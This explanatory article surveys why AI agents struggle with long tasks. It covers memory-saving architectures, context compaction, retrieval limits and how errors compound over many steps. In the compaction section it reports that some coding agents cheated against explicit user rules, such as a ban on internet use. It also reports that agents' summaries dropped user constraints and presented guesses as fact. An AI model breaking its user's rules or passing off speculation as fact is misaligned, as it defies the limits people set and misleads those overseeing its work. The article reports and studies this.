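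Sub-agents save time only if they can work in parallel. In the crafting game, 84% of them ran in parallel, and hard tasks took 73 seconds instead of 180. In web research, where each question depended on the previous answer, fewer than 2% did, and tasks took about 18 times as long as with a single agent.

### Models that store less of the context

Developers can also change the model so that a long context takes less memory and computation. With sparse attention, the newest token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes open-weight models in which a small component uses low-precision arithmetic to score the entries stored for earlier tokens, and attention uses only the highest-scoring ones. The models also compress the entries and store most of their numbers at lower precision.

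At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4's KV cache is about 2% of the size it would be with a common design that uses eight shared sets of keys and values. Llama 3 70B uses that design, and the same reduction would shrink its cache from 328 gigabytes to less than 7.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further with a model that shares stored keys and values between layers and compresses most of them to four bits per number. Most prompt tokens also skip much of the computation in the second half of its 40 layers, so the model uses 8 billion parameters on each token it reads and 16 billion on each token it writes. These savings are large, but sparse attention can miss an important old token if the scoring component scores it too low.

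Linear attention removes the growing cache. Instead of keeping a key and a value for every token, a layer adds each new token to a table of fixed size. State-space models, such as Mamba, also have a fixed-size memory that they update with each token. In both, memory use and computation per token stay constant however long the text is.

Many developers mix the two kinds of layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, uses linear attention in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. If the layers are otherwise alike, this cuts the KV cache to about a quarter of its usual size, but the cache still grows with the context. Hybrids also reduce the attention computation for long contexts, though the total still grows with the square of the context length.

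### Why a fixed memory runs out

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2026) proved that models with a fixed-size memory fail at tasks whose number of possible outputs keeps growing as the task gets larger. Copying a text is an example. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b states, and once the model has read the text, everything it writes depends on which state its memory is in. If there are more than 2^b possible texts, at least two of them leave the memory in the same state, and the model can't reliably reproduce both.

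A one-megabyte memory can hold at most about 530,000 random tokens, at about 15 bits each. Ordinary text is more predictable, so the model could store more of it, but there would still be a limit. Written reasoning doesn't help, because the model has to store what it wrote in the same memory. A transformer with full attention avoids this limit because its KV cache grows with the text.

The same argument applies to an agent that compacts its context and has nowhere else to store information. It also applies to models that keep updating their weights as they work, because the weights take up a fixed amount of space. But a large model's weights could hold far more than a typical state.

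External tools can remove this limit if the model can use them repeatedly. Malach and colleagues proved that a fixed-memory model can learn any task a computer can carry out, given suitable training examples and an external memory it can read and write as it works. A single tool call isn't enough, because the model has to do the rest of the task from its own memory.

In one test, researchers gave small models a pointer that could move along the text and read one token at a time. A Mamba model trained on additions of up to five digits added 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake. The models were less reliable on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between rods. Ten Mamba models were trained on puzzles with up to eight disks, and the best of them solved only 49% of puzzles with twelve disks.

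Malach and colleagues also trained a Mamba model and a transformer of the same size to fix a bug in artificial programs of up to 16 files. When both models learned from a real coding agent's runs, the transformer did better on small programs. Mamba did better on programs larger than those in training, provided it had learned to work through the files a few at a time. The training examples showed the models exactly how to use the tools, so the experiments don't show that a fixed-memory model would discover these methods by itself.

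### When the agent forgets the wrong thing

Every method that limits the context has to discard something before anyone knows what the agent will need later, and a bad choice can be worse than keeping nothing. Dadhich cites a 2025 experiment in which a model cut an 18,282-token context to 122 tokens in one step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, which was lower than with no context.

Chen and colleagues examined the summaries from the failed runs in their test. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done. Other summaries presented a guess as an established fact. This error was more common in runs that ended too early (57%) than in those that used up their actions (46%). These are correlations among failed runs, but they are what one would expect, because an agent may look again for a missing fact but has no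 obvious reason to check a false one in its summary.

Agents can also treat their own plans as facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most instruct the model to include decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish tool results from its own earlier speculation. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original tool results and removing entries that contain only plans or interpretations.

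Training a model to write better summaries is difficult because a bad summary may not cause problems until much later. *RECAP* (2026) notes that the reward at the end of a task covers the whole run, so it gives only indirect information about any one summary. The effect of an early summary also depends on the many actions, and perhaps further summaries, that follow it.

Instructions about how to behave are especially easy to lose. In Salle and colleagues' program-rebuilding task, the first message contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The compaction prompt included an instruction to keep the user's constraints, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9, and the thirtieth 2.7. Later summaries could not restore a rule that an earlier one had dropped. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7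 rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. The next summary kept 81% of these instructions. It lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues also cite a test in which about 17% of users' side constraints survived, though it used mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows.

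A benchmark score may not reveal this kind of loss, because an agent can finish a program while ignoring an instruction not to touch certain files. Developers can protect the original instructions by copying them unchanged into every new context, as Chen and colleagues did in their tests. Instructions that a user adds during the run are harder to protect, because the software first has to identify which messages contain lasting rules.

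## Does retrieval escape the limit?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps most of the text in an external store, so an agent does not have to hold it in context or rely on a summary. This helps much more with some tasks than others.

### How retrieval works

Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits the documents into chunks of, say, 500 tokens, often with overlap in case a cut falls in the middle of an idea. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, typically of about a thousand numbers. The model is trained to produce similar vectors for a question and a passage that answers it.

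When a question arrives, the software also turns it into a vector. It multiplies this vector entry by entry with each chunk's vector and adds up the products to get the chunk's score. The search returns the k chunks with the highest scores. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that many systems combine this with a keyword search, which is safer for names and code. A slower model may then rerank the results. The software pastes the best passages into the context next to the question, and the language model answers.

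In the simplest systems, each stage runs once. In agentic retrieval, the model controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so a single question may take many searches.

### Who says that retrieval meets the same limit?

The claim that retrieval does not escape the limit is mostly an informal inference. Sikka and Sikka's theorem concerns bounded work. They never mention retrieval, and they list systems that combine a model with other components as a possible remedy. *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*, a late 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, states that RAG does not enable a model to "reason in more sophisticated ways over large numbers of documents". One of its examples is a lawyer who wants a summary of hundreds of thousands of emails. But the article attributes this to unsophisticated search and limited context windows, not to the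 amount of computation in each pass.

In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG "inherently unsuitable" for questions about a whole collection, because it assumes that a few passages contain the answer. They support this with experiments, not a proof. Nobody appears to have proved that RAG in general has the same limit as a model without retrieval. That claim could be about the depth of a forward pass, the length of the context or the quality of the search, and the evidence differs for each.

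### A search adds information but no depth

A system that searches once and answers immediately has little serial depth. Turning the question into a vector takes one transformer pass. The system can then score all the passages in parallel and pick the top k in parallel too, since a passage belongs there if fewer than k others score higher. Reading the selected passages takes one more pass. Each stage fits within TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits that a single pass is limited to, so the whole procedure does too if the store counts as part of the input.

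Retrieval leaves the limit on serial depth unchanged for a model that answers without writing any reasoning. Such a model could report row 1,000 of Rule 110 if a retrieved passage listed it, but a passage explaining the rule would not help it predict that row. Many everyday questions need only results that someone has already computed and stored. If the model writes out its reasoning after reading the passages, that adds depth just as it would without retrieval.

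Retrieval can add computational power to a model that is short of memory. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) studies recurrent networks whose memory is much smaller than the text they read. Such a network can't reliably look up an item in a long text, however much reasoning it writes. But a network of constant size can look up items, count them and check whether a set of links forms a tree if it can search the text for patterns. A transformer gains less from retrieval because attention already lets it search its context, but it has the same problem with text that doesn't fit in its window.

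### Each search lengthens the context

With retrieval, the amount of computation per turn is almost independent of the size of the store. For a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, a pass with 5,000 retrieved tokens in the context takes about 153 billion operations, whether the store holds a million tokens or a billion. If a million-token archive were in the context instead, each pass would take about 2,760 billion operations.

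But a long task may need many searches, and each one adds passages to the input. *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* therefore measures the computation of a multi-round system by adding up the input across all rounds. *Follow the Entities* (2026), a study of agents that search company documents and support articles, does the same.

If an agent makes 100 searches that return 5,000 tokens each and keeps all the results, its context grows to 500,000 tokens and it reads about 25 million tokens in total. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, with perfect caching, that input costs about $10. The agent could save money by dropping passages it has finished with.

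Some searches also depend on the results of others. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) analyse groups of agents that each hold part of a text. Looking up one item takes a constant number of rounds of communication, however many agents share the text. But to find the friend of Ben's boss, the agents must first find the boss. In the worst case, a chain of k such links takes about k rounds, and adding agents does not reduce that number.

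### What a vector search can miss

The search has a limit of its own, because a vector with few dimensions can distinguish only so many sets of documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that if a search must be able to return every possible set of k documents out of n, its vectors need at least

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

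dimensions, where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The margin γ is half the minimum gap in score between the relevant documents and the rest, for vectors of length one.

The proof is a packing argument. Each set needs its own query vector, and the vectors for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, because each set contains a document that the other query has to rank lower. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

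With a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of 100. Real requirements are higher. When Weller and colleagues fitted the vectors directly to the right answers, without using text, 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions for pairs, compared with the formula's minimum of 4. Extrapolating from such tests, they estimated that 4,096 dimensions, about the most that researchers use, could cover every pair among 250 million documents.

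They also built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. It has 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?", and exactly two descriptions match each one. The matching pairs all come from the same 46 descriptions and include nearly every possible pair of them. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the matches in their top 100 results, while BM25, a standard keyword search, scored almost perfectly. But when the researchers replaced words with synonyms in a 46-description version, BM25's score fell by 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that was given all 46 original descriptions at once, answered every query correctly.

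Too few dimensions can't explain most of these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-document version when they fitted the vectors directly, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed on it. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate how well the best possible query vectors would do. On nearly every dataset, these query vectors would have found at least 95% of the relevant documents, while actual embedding models rarely found more than half.

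Training helped the models only with queries in their training data. After training on part of LIMIT, one model found all the matches for its training queries but only 7% for new ones. A model that stores a separate vector for each token found 99.8% for new queries. Wikum and colleagues also constructed a search task that a small network can do perfectly but that a broad class of training methods can't learn in a reasonable time. The main obstacle therefore seems to be learning to turn queries into the right vectors.

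The number of dimensions needed also grows slowly with the size of the store. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that about k × log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, are necessary and sufficient to return every set of k documents from a store of n with the largest possible margin. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises this number by only 60%.

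Large sets of documents remain difficult to retrieve. Bangachev and colleagues show that for sets of k documents, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions the vectors have. For sets of 100 documents this is about 0.05, so no vectors could achieve the margin of 0.1 that Weller and colleagues assumed. A search for many documents at once therefore has to rely on small differences in score. If the number of relevant documents per query has no limit, the required dimension can grow much faster. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a case in which it grows exponentially with a parameter of the problem.

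These results apply to search with one vector per document. An agent can also search by keyword, query a database or open the files.

### Why writing to the store makes a difference

A read-only store does not remove the limit on a fixed memory. A deterministic model whose context holds b bits still has only 2^b possible states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. If the model can write to the store, the same context can lead to a different result later, because the store's contents may have changed.

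For a real context, 2^b is so large that the repetition would never matter. The practical difference is whether the system can store intermediate results outside its context. An agent that counts invoices for each of a million suppliers can't keep a million running totals in its context, but it can keep them in a writable file and update one at a time.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a language model with unlimited memory of this kind can simulate any Turing machine, and so run any algorithm. The memory was a dictionary that matched names to values. In each cycle, a short program fetched the next prompt from the dictionary, inserted any stored values it called for and sent it to the model. The program then scanned the output for instructions such as "set this entry to 1" and updated the dictionary. To keep the program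 from doing the real computation itself, Schuurmans restricted it to simple operations that need only a fixed amount of working memory.

The model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, had to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can itself simulate any other Turing machine. Schuurmans chose one with 15 states and two symbols. Each state had its own prompt, with instructions for what to write, which way to move along the tape and which prompt to use next. One state has the same instructions for both symbols, which left 29 cases to check. The model got all 29 right. It was set to run without randomness, so it would give the same correct output whenever one of these cases came up, however long the computation ran.

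The model needed no extra training, but it was running a program that Schuurmans had written, and the prompts were fragile. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to if-then-else instructions. The simulation is also extremely slow, because every move of the Turing machine takes a full call to the model.

An agent doesn't strictly need a separate store, because unlimited written reasoning can serve the same purpose, as *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) also proves. In practice, a separate store helps because the agent can go straight to the entry it needs.

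Coding agents can already use their files as a writable store, so a proof about read-only retrieval would not apply to them. But they won't necessarily use this store well, as Salle and colleagues' test of saved histories suggests.

### One fact or a count of everything

An archive of 1,000 contracts, each 1,000 tokens long, contains a million tokens. A search returns the five contracts that best match the question, or 5,000 tokens.

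One contract is enough to answer a question about when the lease on a warehouse in Leeds ends. If it is among the five retrieved, the model has everything it needs after reading 0.5% of the archive. On Fable 5.2, those 5,000 tokens cost four cents. Reading the whole archive would cost $8, although follow-up questions would cost about 20 cents each while the archive stayed in the cache.

If the question is how many of the contracts have an arbitration clause, the search will probably return five that do. Those results establish that there are at least five, but they give no information about the other 995. A perfect search would have the same problem. Any unread contract could change the count, so something has to examine all of them.

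| Method | Contracts read | Total input (tokens) | Input cost on Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 5 | 5,000 | $0.04 |
| Whole archive in one prompt | 1,000 | 1 million | $8.00 |
| 200 batches, all kept in the context | 1,000 | 100.5 million | $29.90 |
| 200 batches, keeping only a running count | 1,000 | About 1 million | About $8.00 |

The running count is a small memory that the agent can write to, and it uses less than a third of the resources needed to keep every batch. The agent could also split the batches among 200 sub-agents and add up their answers, which would take less time but require the same total amount of reading. Similarly, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that the total work of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones grows in proportion to the string's length, however many agents share it. Their proof uses a simplified form of attention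 that covers ordinary transformers with fixed precision.

If the wording is predictable, a conventional program could search all the contracts for the word "arbitration" in about a second, without using any tokens on them. Otherwise, a model could read every contract once in advance and record whether it has an arbitration clause. Later questions about arbitration would then need only a database query.

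### Tests on whole collections

In CorpusQA, Lu and colleagues tested such questions on collections of financial reports, university data and property records. One question is how many companies took in more cash from financing than from operations. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with three methods. The memory agent reads the whole collection in pieces and updates a fixed-size set of notes as it goes.

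| Size of the collection (tokens) | Whole collection in the context | Standard RAG | Memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 80.2% | 55.9% | 67.6% |
| 1 million | 50.7% | 17.4% | 45.0% |
| 4 million | Too long | 2.4% | 22.1% |
| 10 million | Too long | 1.2% | 11.1% |

Retrieval did worst at every size. In seven of the eight tests at the two largest sizes (four sets of documents at each size), RAG retrieved fewer chunks than there were documents, which made an accurate answer impossible. The memory agent read everything, but its accuracy also fell to 11%. A human expert with 90 minutes per question also did worse as the size increased, getting nine of 12 right at the smallest size, six at a million tokens and none at the larger sizes.

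Lu and colleagues did not test agents that search repeatedly. Their method for producing the correct answers suggests a better approach than any in the table. They had models extract the key figures from most of the documents, put the figures in a database and ran a query for each question. The system in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) works this way. It creates a structured record of the collection in advance and translates each question into a formal query. It did substantially better than both common RAG systems and models with the documents in their context, on two new datasets about hotels and the football World Cup and on an existing public benchmark. However, someone has to decide what to record before knowing the questions.

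Many questions require more than a single fact but less than a full count. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) contains 362 questions about 45 research papers, and 165 of the questions have more than five correct items, each with its own evidence in the text. A search that always returns five short passages would usually miss some of these items, while an agent could keep searching until it stopped finding new ones.

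Repeated searching helps in practice. *SagaScale* (2026) compared three ways of answering questions about full-length novels. Agents that searched repeatedly beat a single search with nearly every model, and their accuracy fell least as the books got longer. But putting the whole book in the context easily beat both kinds of retrieval when the model could handle a text that long.

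## How errors build up over many steps

An agent can have enough passes, depth and memory for a job and still fail because it makes a mistake partway through. In the simplest model of this, the agent gets each task step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job. The chance of finishing n steps is then

P(success) = p^n

so the longest job it can finish with a success rate of s has ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

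| Accuracy per task step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single questions, but it lets a system complete tasks ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

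### The claim that language models are doomed

In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) applied the formula to tokens instead of task steps. He wrote that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The slides also list the constant number of computational steps as a weakness, but neither argument depends on the other. He was still making the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

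The formula gives no value for e, so it can't predict the length at which a model will fail. If e were 1%, half of all answers would go wrong within 69 tokens, which is about a paragraph. A model would need an error rate below one in 14,000 to have an even chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an error.

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the formula assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun acknowledged in the 2024 podcast interview that independence is a strong assumption, and Lex Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth.

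The assumption about recovery matters most. A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice the problem and replace it, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed. Miranda suggests modelling an agent as being either on or off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and gets back with probability r, its chance of being on track settles at

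r / (r + e)

With e = 1% and r = 20%, this is 95%, whether the agent has taken 100 steps or 100,000. With r = 0, it is zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) formalizes the second case and concludes that a system with a constant error rate cannot in general handle ever-longer tasks. Miranda proposes testing which model fits systems that have a reliable checker, such as the proof checker Lean, but reports no results.

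### Testing execution alone

When a model fails a long task, it may have chosen a bad plan, lacked some knowledge or made a slip while following a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only slips were possible. They gave each model the knowledge it needed in a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. They also supplied the plan by naming one or more words in every turn, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. If "river" is 42 and "stone" is −17, for example, the total goes from 0 to 42 to 25.

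In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and answered without written reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task didn't require the extra knowledge a larger model might have.

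The models' accuracy fell as the turns went by, which the simple formula doesn't account for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

Even when the history was entirely correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that the longer context did some harm. This effect shrank as models got larger and almost disappeared above 200 billion parameters. But even these largest models became less accurate as the number of errors in their history grew. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that training teaches models to continue a text in the most probable way, and a list of wrong sums is most likely to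 continue with another wrong sum. Sinha and colleagues found the same effect in agents doing simulated household tasks, answering research questions and shopping online.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 was the same even if every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the mistakes did no harm. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason, while prompting them to check their own answers helped only partly. Compaction could therefore make an agent more accurate by removing its old mistakes. It could also make the agent less accurate, as in the failed runs where a summary presented a guess as fact.

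Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column shows the error rate each result would imply if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

| Model, with written reasoning | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
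| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six steps. This failure probably reflects what the models had learned to do in a single pass rather than the architecture's limit on serial depth. Adding up a list lies within TC0, so a transformer could in principle do it in one pass.

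The task is much simpler than real work, where an agent has to choose among many actions and can often undo a bad one. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed after its first mistake, even if the model later corrected it. They also describe their results as observations about current models, and further training might change those results.

### Does written reasoning break down after 20 or 30 steps?

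Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, make a more pessimistic claim. They argue that models lose track of an exact state as their reasoning gets longer, because attention spreads over more and more text. They assume that the chance of a mistake rises steadily, so that at step i it is

ε_i = ε₀ + g × i

where ε₀ is a baseline error rate and g is the increase per step. Their main theorem states that the chance of getting through m steps without a mistake is then at most

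exp(−m × ε₀ − g × m × (m + 1) / 2)

The bound holds because the chance of a perfect run is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A step with error rate x has a 1 − x chance of being right, which is never more than e^(−x). Multiplying these exponentials adds up the error rates, and the sum 1 + 2 + … + m gives the term that grows with the square of m.

The theorem therefore shows what follows from a rising error rate but does not prove that transformers have one. Guo and colleagues say that the total capacity of attention is far larger than their tasks need. They found that attention became more spread out as reasoning went on, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to the important tokens, which they did not measure.

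Their main test used puzzles in which a model had to rearrange 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. They counted a puzzle's steps as the fewest swaps needed to solve it. For GPT-4o, they estimated a baseline error rate of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points per step.

| Steps | Constant 2% error rate | Rising error rate | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% | 34% |
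| 50 | 36% | 10% | Under 10% |

The rising rate fits well partly because Guo and colleagues chose its values to match these results, but a statistical test on 5,000 puzzles also favoured it over a constant rate. They call the number of steps at which accuracy drops to 50% the deterministic horizon. It was 22 for GPT-4o and between 19 and 31 for the models they tested.

The tests covered twelve models: GPT-4o, o3 and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, two Llama models and two Qwen models. On puzzles of more than 20 steps, the models solved 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with a program that could search for the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 35% to 94%. The program did the whole search and never made a mistake, so these figures are an upper limit on how much a tool could help.

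Guo and colleagues also tried to improve the models without tools. Asking for longer reasoning added about one percentage point, and telling the models how many swaps they needed added about six. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions added 0.9 points. They interpret this as support for a ceiling set by the architecture, but one small model trained on 5,000 examples is weak evidence for that. Training also seems to matter, since o3-mini had the longest horizon and they attribute this to its reasoning strategies. In 21% of the failures they classified, the model stopped too early.

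In slides for a conference talk, Guo and colleagues claim more broadly that attention can no longer track an exact state after about 20 steps. They say they would reconsider if a model without tools scored 76% to 94% beyond that point. In Sinha and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had already kept an exact running total over 2,176 steps with about 80% accuracy. This is evidence against a general limit of 20 or 30 steps, but it does not refute the result for the puzzles, because a total is much easier to track than the order of 16 items.

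The twelve models did not include GPT-5 or any model released in 2026. Researchers have since tested stronger models on other multi-step tasks, but those results don't settle whether the stronger models would also fail these puzzles after about 30 swaps.

### A million steps without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers.

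MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model outputs the next move and the resulting position. No call includes the earlier history, so the context stays short and old mistakes cannot influence new answers.

The system also takes a vote on every move. It keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If a single response is right with probability p, and all the wrong responses agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

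1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in 1,000 for short responses. At exactly that rate, the formula gives these results for 20 disks:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER accepted an answer once it led every other answer by three votes. Voting works only if mistakes are mostly independent, because a mistake the model keeps repeating will get more votes than the right answer. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and badly formatted ones often came from confused reasoning. MAKER therefore discarded both kinds and asked the model again, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

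Reliability on this scale is expensive because it takes so many responses, more than three million in this run. The vote lead required for each move grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows as s × ln(s), and a job twice as long costs slightly more than twice as much. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with other commercial models. The votes on a move can run in parallel, but the moves have to happen in order.

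Voting on every move is essential. If each response covered 5,000 moves, only about one in 150 would be entirely correct, and the system would need a very large number of responses to find two that agreed. This probably explains why Sinha and colleagues, who compared final answers after many steps, gained little from majority voting.

An ordinary program solves the same puzzle in about a second, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They were testing whether small, random mistakes limit how long a task models can complete, and found no such limit in this case. But the puzzle is unusually convenient because the researchers supplied the strategy, a few numbers describe the whole position, and two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. In most long jobs, someone must first work out the steps, and two good answers may look quite different. Meyerson and colleagues report promising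 early results from a version that divides up multiplication problems by itself.

### Do agents have a half-life?

For real jobs there is usually no agreed list of steps to count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead, as METR does in its measurements. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. Success then declines like radioactive decay:

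P(success) = 0.5^(t / T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks should complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

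People did not fit the curve as well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would therefore predict 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at fixing their earlier mistakes.

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change:

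P(success) = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two curves give very different predictions:

| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
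| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

A falling failure rate implies more success on very long tasks, but less on short ones, than a constant rate would. But the 99% figures are extrapolations. With the human value of 0.37, a person with a ten-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than half a second, so the curve is hard to believe for very short tasks. METR uses a third type of curve, which fits slightly better and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

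The failure rate could fall as tasks get longer even if agents don't learn as they work. The analysis compares success on shorter and longer tasks, and it doesn't track when in a run an agent failed. Ord had noted in 2025 that a mixture of tasks could produce the same pattern. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, success on the hard ones drops quickly with length, and most of the remaining successes come from easier ones. The combined failure rate then falls even if it is constant for each kind of task.

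Newer models fail less often at every stage, but k has hardly changed, so Ord still sees an important gap between agents and people on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists among the field's open questions whether long-horizon reliability scales at all.

### Longer contexts or harder tasks?

Recent agents still do worse on longer tasks, but it is often unclear whether this is because they have more chances to make a mistake, face harder problems or have more text to read. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six models on command-line tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%, so after six segments 47% and 16% of their runs, respectively, were still successful.

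Those figures can't confirm the formula p^n, because the averages are geometric means, which by definition give the final success rate when raised to the sixth power. All six models failed the same 29 of the 90 tasks they all attempted, which is harder to explain by random slips. Some tasks probably contain an obstacle that would make every model fail even if it made no random slips.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives credit for partial progress as well as for finished tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 32 of 77 tasks. Several weaker systems earned much more partial credit than we would expect from their completion rates, so they often completed much of a task before something went wrong.

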